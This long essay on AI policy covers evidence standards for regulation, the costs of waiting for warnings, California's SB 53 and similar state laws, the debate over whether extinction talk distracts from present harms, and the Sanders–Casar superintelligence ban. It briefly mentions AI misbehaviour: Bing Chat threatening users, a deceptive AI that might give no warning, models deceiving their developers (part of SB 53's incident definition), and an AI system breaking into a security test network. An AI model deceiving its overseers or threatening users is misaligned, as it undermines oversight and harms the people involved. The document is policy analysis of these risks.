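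Other measures would help or do harm depending on how AI develops. If AI is a normal technology, governments should want many competing developers and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. If AI is about to become an uncontrollable superintelligence, the same policies could make it available to everyone. Licensing a few developers looks sensible in that case, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if AI is normal, it would create single points of failure, because thousands of products would depend on a few models and share their flaws. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They think a compromise between the two approaches would not work, and recommend cautiously promoting openness while preparing to change course.

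In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had accepted their account of the economy, since growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But he thought a calm economy was compatible with serious danger, and that AI's risks in hacking and biology were abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

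Kapoor and Narayanan agree with him that the two questions are separate. Their economic argument relies on slow diffusion, but an attacker, they write, does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. What matters for misuse is whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They disagree with Thompson about the remedy. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it has these features:

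- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

They think such measures would be costly and would not last. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to add more and more restrictions, perhaps including limits on where researchers can move. They note that the US government once tried to limit encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

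A delay of a few months may be more useful than they suggest, because defenders can use the time to fix their systems. They accept this for one modest proposal, voluntary testing before release. They also admit that resilience needs many public bodies to work well together, and that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures with broad support, such as transparency and audits.

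Resilience works best against harm that people can contain. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, and a laboratory that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a terrorist whether or not AI helped him. Such defences are less certain to stop an AI system that can outwit the people running them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to notice when systems behave badly in minor roles and never give them important ones. Anyone who doubts this will think resilience is necessary but not enough.

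### Why the evidence may be lopsided

A high standard of evidence is fair only if evidence of danger would be found when the danger is real. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that it would.

Researchers study what they can measure. They can easily count how often a chatbot insults a group of people, and developers can train it to stop. But it may still associate some groups with worse traits in ways that are harder to detect, and a policymaker who looked only at the count would conclude that the developers had solved the problem.

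Evidence is also easier to find for harms that have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Even with a one in ten chance of disaster on every flight, nine successes in a row would have had a 39% probability, so the record was weak evidence of safety.

Companies also control much of the information. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what caused them. Casper and colleagues add that technology companies employ or fund many of the academics who study AI, and so influence which questions get answered.

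Their most provocative comparison is with tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three statements that sound much alike, with the subjects removed, and invite readers to guess the sources. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act without reasonably positive evidence. Another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

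The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but people with honest doubts would use the same words. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because doctors in 1965 could study millions of smokers, but nobody can study past extinctions. Damage to the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted it before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

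Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 paper, including a vice-president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the paper did not disclose. A later note said that several had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The paper should have disclosed these ties, but they do not affect whether its argument for a high standard of evidence is sound.

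Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one way industry might shape the evidence. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that companies capture regulators through comments alone. Their result does not bear on the research that companies fund or keep private, which worries Casper and colleagues most.

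### Rules that produce information

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label supplies the missing information.

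They list 15 process goals that a government could adopt without first deciding which AI risks are real, such as requiring developers to register their most powerful systems, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessments, describe their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully met nine of them and partly met five. The United States had fully met one, by setting up a government institute to study AI safety.

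Without rules that require developers to document risks, companies have a reason to avoid learning too much about them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. If every developer has to document risks and courts can compare their records, keeping sparse records becomes a liability.

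One objection to the rules is that they would burden developers. Supporters reply that documentation costs far less than a ban and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding parts. This reply is convincing for those companies, but less so for a small one with no compliance staff, so it matters which developers a law covers.

The other objection is that reporting rules could lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but say it would be because the information had persuaded policymakers, and a democracy should not need protection from information. That is a good answer when officials read the reports carefully, but they underrate the chance that a frightening, unrepresentative incident will produce a bad law.

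The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want more transparency and suggest a registry of capable models. Casper and colleagues accept that a government may sometimes postpone a ban for lack of evidence. The two groups differ mainly over whether to require disclosure by law now or first study what developers should disclose.

### When waiting pays

How much evidence to demand depends partly on the chance of getting it in time, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI will cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit the official likes. A policy that costs 5 would halve the risk. With no policy at all, the expected loss is 20. Acting now costs

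5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15

in expectation. He could also wait and adopt the policy only after a warning. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, a warning arrives in time for the policy to work as well as it would today. With a timely warning he pays 5 and still has a 50% chance of losing 1,000, which comes to 505. Without one he loses the full 1,000. Waiting therefore costs

0.02 × [505q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 20 − 9.9q

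and is the better choice only if q exceeds about 0.51. The attraction of waiting is that he pays for the policy only if he needs it. In the asteroid case, q was close to one.

The answer is sensitive to the probability of the danger, as the table shows.

| Chance of the loss | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 − 4.95q | there is any chance of a timely warning |
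| 2% | 15 | 20 − 9.9q | q is above 0.51 |
| 5% | 30 | 50 − 24.75q | q is above 0.81 |
| 10% | 55 | 100 − 49.5q | q is above 0.91 |

Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this table to support their complaint. Some informed people give estimates below 1% and others above 10%, and these call for completely different policies. However, an official who refuses to make an estimate still has to choose, and one who waits is betting that the danger is small or that the warning will come early.

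The example leaves out several things that could change the result. For instance, it assumes that a warning never comes when there is no danger. If false alarms had a 20% chance, the expected loss from waiting would rise by about 1, and q would have to exceed 0.60.

It also assumes that today's policy is as good as a later one. Suppose the official understands AI so poorly that his policy would cut the risk by only a quarter, and the law would be too hard to amend later. Acting now would then cost 5 + 15 = 20, no better than doing nothing, and even a small chance of a timely warning would make waiting worthwhile. If he could instead repeal the policy once the danger proved imaginary, saving 3 of the 5, acting now would cost only about 12, and waiting would be better only if q were above 0.80. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it is therefore easier to justify on weak evidence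 than a permanent one.

The example also leaves out the value of gathering information. If q is 0.4, waiting costs about 16 and acting now costs 15, so acting now is better. A reporting law that costs 0.5 and raises q to 0.7 would lower the total cost of waiting to about 13.6, making waiting the better choice. This supports process rules, provided that the reports really raise q and somebody acts on the warning. Hanson's point that money invested now buys more work later can be another reason to wait, if money can speed up the policy.

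### Commitments with a trigger

A warning is less useful if people spend two years arguing about what it means. To deal with this, an *if-then commitment* sets in advance what action a future finding will trigger. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to bypass the safeguards.

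The official and his colleague could both sign such a commitment. He expects the condition never to be met, so he thinks signing will require almost nothing of him. She expects it to be met within two years and wants the response ready. The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues call for would set similar commitments for governments by matching possible findings, such as a particular ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Governments already use rules of this kind in fiscal and disaster policy.

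AI companies have gone further than governments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such efforts were still voluntary, and a company that set its own threshold for acting could change it when a valuable new model came close to reaching it.

The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. The UK AI Security Institute reported the first successful attacks on its easy and its hardest test networks only about eight months apart. If a response takes a year to organise, one triggered by a successful attack on the hardest network would have been ready a year too late. Slow preparations, such as building an inspection body, have to start before any trigger is reached.

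An economic indicator can be a good trigger for an economic policy. For example, Anthropic has proposed expanding support for workers when unemployment reaches about 10%, and the unemployment rate measures the harm that the support addresses. The government would still have to decide whether a rise caused by an ordinary recession should count.

As a trigger for policy on catastrophic risk, unemployment is much weaker. The official earlier gave a 40% weight to disruption coming first, 40% to catastrophe coming first and 20% to disruption being the route. Suppose the chances that an economic warning would arrive in time are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4 in those cases. Then

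q = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.44

and waiting for the economy costs slightly more than acting now. If tests of dangerous abilities would give a timely warning in half of the cases that the economic indicator misses, using both triggers raises q to 0.72, and waiting becomes the better choice. So the official has no need to ignore the economy, but he should not make it the only trigger. He could let large job losses tighten safety rules without letting steady employment delay them. AI's share of the work in AI research, or the share of national income going to wages, would also make a better trigger than the unemployment rate.

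### What legislatures did next

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after the veto. The bill drew on a working group that recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to California Senate District 11. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the group, had also co-written the 2024 paper with 16 others. The demand for a high standard of evidence thus led to a law made up largely of process rules, close to what Casper and colleagues had proposed.

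*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. They must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and what they do when a model crosses one. They must also follow it, which gives their if-then commitments some legal force. Each company still chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

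Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest developers normally send the office a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally, which may include models that never reach the market.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53's approach as building the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) likewise presents the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because it lets companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. The experts and the industry overlap closely. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group and contributed to *Trust but Verify*,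 has since joined Anthropic.

Critics doubt that California's SB 53 provides enough verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

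The definition of a critical incident could exclude near misses, which someone waiting for a warning would want to hear about. It covers physical injuries from a loss of control, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify if it injured nobody, did less than a billion dollars in damage, and the model had not deceived its developer. The individual reports are also exempt from public records requests, though the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

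New York and Illinois have followed California. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois modelled its law on those of the other two states. The Illinois law is the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The dates in the table come mainly from DLA Piper (2026).

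| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Every year, from January 2028 |

People who otherwise disagree about regulation support this path. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from many countries ask policymakers for reporting systems that would produce evidence about AI's risks.

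The state laws may not last in their present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that two members of Congress drafted in June to override state AI laws for three years. But Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, considered federal legislation unlikely in the near term and saw the three state laws as the start of a national framework.

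If a developer reports something alarming under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services reviews the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the law does not specify what any of them should do next. This leaves one part of the evidence dilemma almost unaddressed. The law makes California officials more likely to receive a warning, but they could still spend the time it gives them arguing about whether the evidence is strong enough.

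## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

A legislature that spends its time on warnings of extinction may have less time for people whom AI is already harming. Many people who accept the priority claim, that present harms should get attention and money first, rely on this point. Their argument has three premises:

1. The public, legislators and funders have limited attention.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of the attention they give to AI.
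3. That attention would otherwise have gone to present harms and led to action on them.

If all three are true, talk of extinction reduces action on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. Whether the danger of extinction is real does not settle whether the argument is right.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 30 hearings a year, ten of them on AI's present harms, and then decides to hold four on extinction. Those four could replace hearings on present harms, leaving six, or hearings on broadband, leaving all ten. After hearing the warnings, members might even decide that AI matters more than they had thought and hold 14 hearings on present harms as well as the four on extinction.

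### From *Nature* to Mollick

The argument spread in 2023. That May, more than 100 AI professors, along with other scholars and company executives, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Volunteers who collected the signatures wrote in TIME that the most common concern they heard was that the statement distracted from present harms.

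In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that such talk also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

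Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had published a more careful version on 30 May, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Narayanan later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.) They accepted that recent progress had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely to wipe out humanity, but they thought other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They also put a dilemma to the statement's signatories. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres. If the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, harms that people can reduce now should come first. They wrote that extreme risks should be part of the conversation but "should not dominate it".

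The dilemma leaves out a danger that is ten years away and takes ten years to prepare for. It is also dated, because some people in the industry now accept its first half. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the argument again in November 2026. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". But he complains that the subject is taking attention from "1,000 other things" that are already going to happen. He wants policies that encourage firms to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He also wants people to discuss how AI is damaging schools and how it might become a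 tutor for every child.

Mollick's argument makes a point about timing that the 2023 versions mostly lacked. He says most chief executives he talks to don't know what to do with AI, and most don't want pure automation. If he is right, governments can still influence what firms choose, and may find it much harder once firms have reorganised. But Mollick doesn't measure how much attention talk of extinction takes up, or show what the public would discuss instead.

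### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence of four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction, and concluded that the argument was largely unsupported.

The first is more hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction, and it could have caused both the investment and the worry.

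Critics also say that talk of extinction lets executives dominate policy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives have long had such influence in many industries, and that tobacco and energy executives used it to play down risks.

The third alleged effect is that companies steer public discussion towards the future. In February 2024, however, Google took an image generator offline because it was producing biased and historically inaccurate pictures, a present harm that was damaging the company's brand.

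Critics say that politicians write laws about future AI and neglect the present. California did the opposite in 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed more than a dozen on current problems. President Biden's 2023 executive order also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so people can lose protection from present harms for reasons that have little to do with talk of extinction.

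Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data may help people now but do little to prevent an AI takeover. They argue persuasively that critics have not shown that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but it still might. One of the paper's seven authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so readers might want evidence from people with less of a stake.

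### What happens when people read about doom

The best such evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

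The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great the impact would be.

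The headlines about existential threats slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument applied to individuals, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
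|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

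The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those tests would appear significant by chance alone.

Only one of the seven changes is a decrease. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Supporters of the distraction argument could cite only this result, and it did not recur in the third study, which was larger and asked about impact on the same scale.

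This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job loss. It is weaker evidence about what three years of such headlines might do, because participants read for only a few minutes and answered straight away. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas newspaper editors have limited space on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, points out that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

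### Legislative time and research money

Nobody appears to have measured these as carefully, but the November 2026 midterms offer some evidence. After months of public warnings about extinction, US voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Data centres' effects on electricity bills, water and noise are clearly present harms. However, some people may have voted for the measures because they feared superintelligence, so the result does not show that the two concerns are separate.

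Funding for work on present harms also continued after the 2023 statement. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That is an increase from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Even so, the grants might have been larger if nobody had mentioned extinction.

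There is better evidence of displacement inside single organisations. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, describes how Britain's AI Security Institute has shifted from evaluating ethical concerns to evaluating cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. An institute with a fixed number of staff can't take on new subjects without giving something up. But the shift is only partly towards distant dangers, since cyberattacks were already doing damage in 2026. The British government also hosted an international summit in 2023 where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential danger. The organisers said they had left bias and misinformation to other bodies already working on them.

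Commercial competition can displace useful work even without talk of extinction. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) cites a report that the Chinese company Baidu made employees suspend drug discovery research and hand over their computer chips so that the company could build a rival to ChatGPT.

The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about public concern but stronger as a claim about agencies with fixed budgets. A critic of extinction talk could strengthen it by counting a legislature's hearings or a funder's grants on present harms before and after a surge of warnings, and comparing the change with that in places where the warnings got less coverage.

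### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price thinks *Nature*'s editors made a more basic mistake. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) appeals to the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A hospital emergency room examines many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one patient with a heart attack would be much worse. A criminal court accepts the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

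An invented example shows how far the bar can fall. Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion and would remove 1% of a risk, and a government values each life at $1 million. If the disaster would kill 8 million people, the programme is worth its cost when

probability × 0.01 × $8 trillion > $1 billion

which means a probability above 1 in 80. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the bar is 1,000 times lower, at 1 in 80,000.

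Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that this is normal for new risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch. The second objection is that the rule would let anyone stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and says that in practice people have to rely on experts to decide which dangers are worth investigating. He thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities that leading scientists give are far from tiny.

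His argument works well against someone who wants to stop talking about extinction. It does little against Lazar and colleagues or Mollick, who already agree that the subject deserves some attention and object to how much it gets. Clearing a low bar can be reason enough to consider a subject, but not to give it half of all attention.

Taken further, the same arithmetic could justify spending nothing on present harms. At a probability of 10%, the $1 billion programme would be worth $8 trillion, far more than any campaign against discriminatory hiring software. Price does not draw that conclusion, and wants people to attend to both kinds of risk and the connections between them. A committed maximiser would need some other reason to fund work on present harms, such as diminishing returns (the hundredth billion will not remove as much risk as the first) or the view that society owes most to people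 who are badly off today.

### When jobs come first

If attention is scarce, attention to jobs could also crowd out catastrophic risk, and present harms start with an advantage. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, but that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

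A government could also deal with the economic problem and wrongly think it had dealt with AI as a whole. Suppose it introduces retraining and wage insurance in 2027, and unemployment stays at 4%. Ministers might reasonably call the policy a success and move on, although neither measure makes it harder for an AI agent to break into a power company. The people who design such policies are mostly labour economists, who have no particular reason to notice the remaining security risk.

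Another problem with putting present harms strictly first is that AI will probably cause some unfairness and job loss every year it is in use, so officials who wait until they have dealt with these harms will never get to extinction risk. The claim that present harms should take priority is more plausible if it means giving them a larger share of the budget than if it means dealing with them first.

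Some work serves both aims, so the choice between them is less stark. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, if people lose the ability to agree on facts, they may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. Protecting workers' political influence would also serve both aims if gradual disempowerment is a real danger.

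Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that worries about mass unemployment or extinction distract policymakers from the danger of a financial crash. Developers finance many data centres with loans that fall due within a few years, so a crash could come even if AI does transform the economy, but later than investors expect. An official who put economic evidence first but looked only at jobs could also miss this danger.

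### Carlini's coal plant

Carlini thinks people who worry about present harms from AI and people who worry about future ones should work together. In a talk to language-model researchers in 2025, he compared them to protesters outside a coal power station. Some live nearby and complain about soot, while others come from far away and warn about the climate. A third group holds signs saying that pollution is good for you. Carlini thinks the first two groups are natural allies against the third. He discloses that he works at Anthropic and would benefit financially if language models succeed.

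The analogy holds where one remedy solves both problems, as closing the plant gets rid of both the soot and the carbon dioxide. But many AI policies are more like a filter on the chimney, which would satisfy the neighbours and do nothing for the climate. Correcting a biased hiring program, for example, does not make a more capable system controllable. On some questions the allies would want opposite policies, since a person who fears concentrated corporate power may favour models that anyone can download, while a person who fears biological weapons may oppose them.

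Restricting data centres is closer to closing the plant. It could hold down electricity bills and slow the training of more powerful models. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt their construction. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes the aim as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", but much of the bill's support came from people angry about power bills and noise. Such allies can support the same policy for different reasons, but they may disagree about when to end it. The neighbours might accept a data centre that paid for its own power, but people who fear superintelligence would not.

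### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders is the best-known politician to campaign on both dangers. In a Senate speech in early December 2026, he called AI a national emergency, citing threats to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being before turning to the future of humanity. He said some people would call him an alarmist, but he would "rather be safe than sorry".

In September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

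*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each said they would halt or delay development if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards. The bill would replace such promises with a legal duty, a much stronger response than California's requirement that companies publish and follow their own thresholds.

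Most of the objections concern how much the ban would cover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from Sanders's Senate office, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The term usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the strongest models of late 2026 could arguably meet the bill's definition already. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which include the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits.

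Some people who take the danger seriously think the bill goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and might support a pause lasting several years, but opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors and asked for "a more measured approach". The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

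The bill provides no unemployment benefits or retraining, but its broad definition would greatly affect jobs. A system that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks is close to one that could replace most office workers. If the ban worked, it would prevent much of the mass unemployment that Sanders fears, but it would also prevent many of the benefits of AI that could do such work.

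Bernie Sanders's record is a small piece of evidence against the distraction argument. In the same year that he took up superintelligence, he campaigned on data centres and proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, so that the public would share the wealth. But one senator who takes up unusually many causes is a poor guide to Congress as a whole, and proposing bills takes less time than passing them. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce the ban in 2027. His side will then have a Senate majority, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), but President Trump, who describes AI as a race that America must win, could veto the ban.

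### Does the warning serve the industry?

Parts of the American and British left think Sanders is helping the companies he attacks. They accuse him of "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so advertises it. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* makes this case and describes AI as elaborate autocomplete. The writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game.

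In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, Marx (2026) thinks Sanders repeats the industry's claims, including that AI will eliminate vast numbers of jobs, while Ocasio-Cortez listens to people whom AI has already hurt, such as victims of fake pornographic images. On this view, putting job loss first would be no better than putting extinction first, because both rest on the assumption that AI is very powerful.

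Phillips, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, replies that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is that false alarms make people slow to respond when a real wolf arrives, not that wolves don't exist. Phillips also points to people with no product to sell, such as independent academics and the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the danger to banks. That danger is much smaller than extinction, but Phillips claims only that advanced AI may be far more dangerous than the sceptics allow.

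The sceptics have good reason to question motives. An executive who wants investors to think his product is powerful has a reason to warn of extinction whether or not the danger is real, so his warning is weak evidence. This does not apply to Coxon, who gave up his job, though he could be sincere and mistaken. Companies that use warnings of extinction as marketing also take a risk, because frightened legislators may write bills like Sanders's.

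The sceptics' account of the technology is out of date. Scherer cites a finding that AI made programmers 19% slower, but by 2026 one firm's developers had doubled their output of code changes with AI. In the same year, an AI system broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Calling that system autocomplete doesn't make real networks any safer from it. This evidence doesn't show that AI will cause extinction, but it does mean that sceptics need an argument about what AI can do and can't rely on pointing out who profits from the warnings.

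### Using unrest to win a ban

The most radical attempt to join the two causes is *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper that Sterri and Peder Skjelbred wrote for the journal *Philosophy of AI*. It proposes using anger about lost jobs to win a lasting international ban on advanced AI research.

The proposal is a reply to other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argued that preventing small AI accidents might make people complacent, and that it could be better to let some happen and use them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred think this is hard to justify morally and may not work. Companies could describe a small accident as a fault they can fix, a huge one might come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning.

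Sterri and Skjelbred argue that job losses would be harder to dismiss. If AI displaced workers quickly in many countries, unions could demand a ban from their governments and coordinate across borders, and small businesses might join them. Speed matters because workers who lose their jobs gradually may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

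They acknowledge that this is ethically dubious, but defend it by saying that society normally lets firms replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But their strategy is meant to stop the technology before most of those benefits arrive. The workers would suffer the usual harms of automation without that justification, and without the help that might have made those harms bearable.

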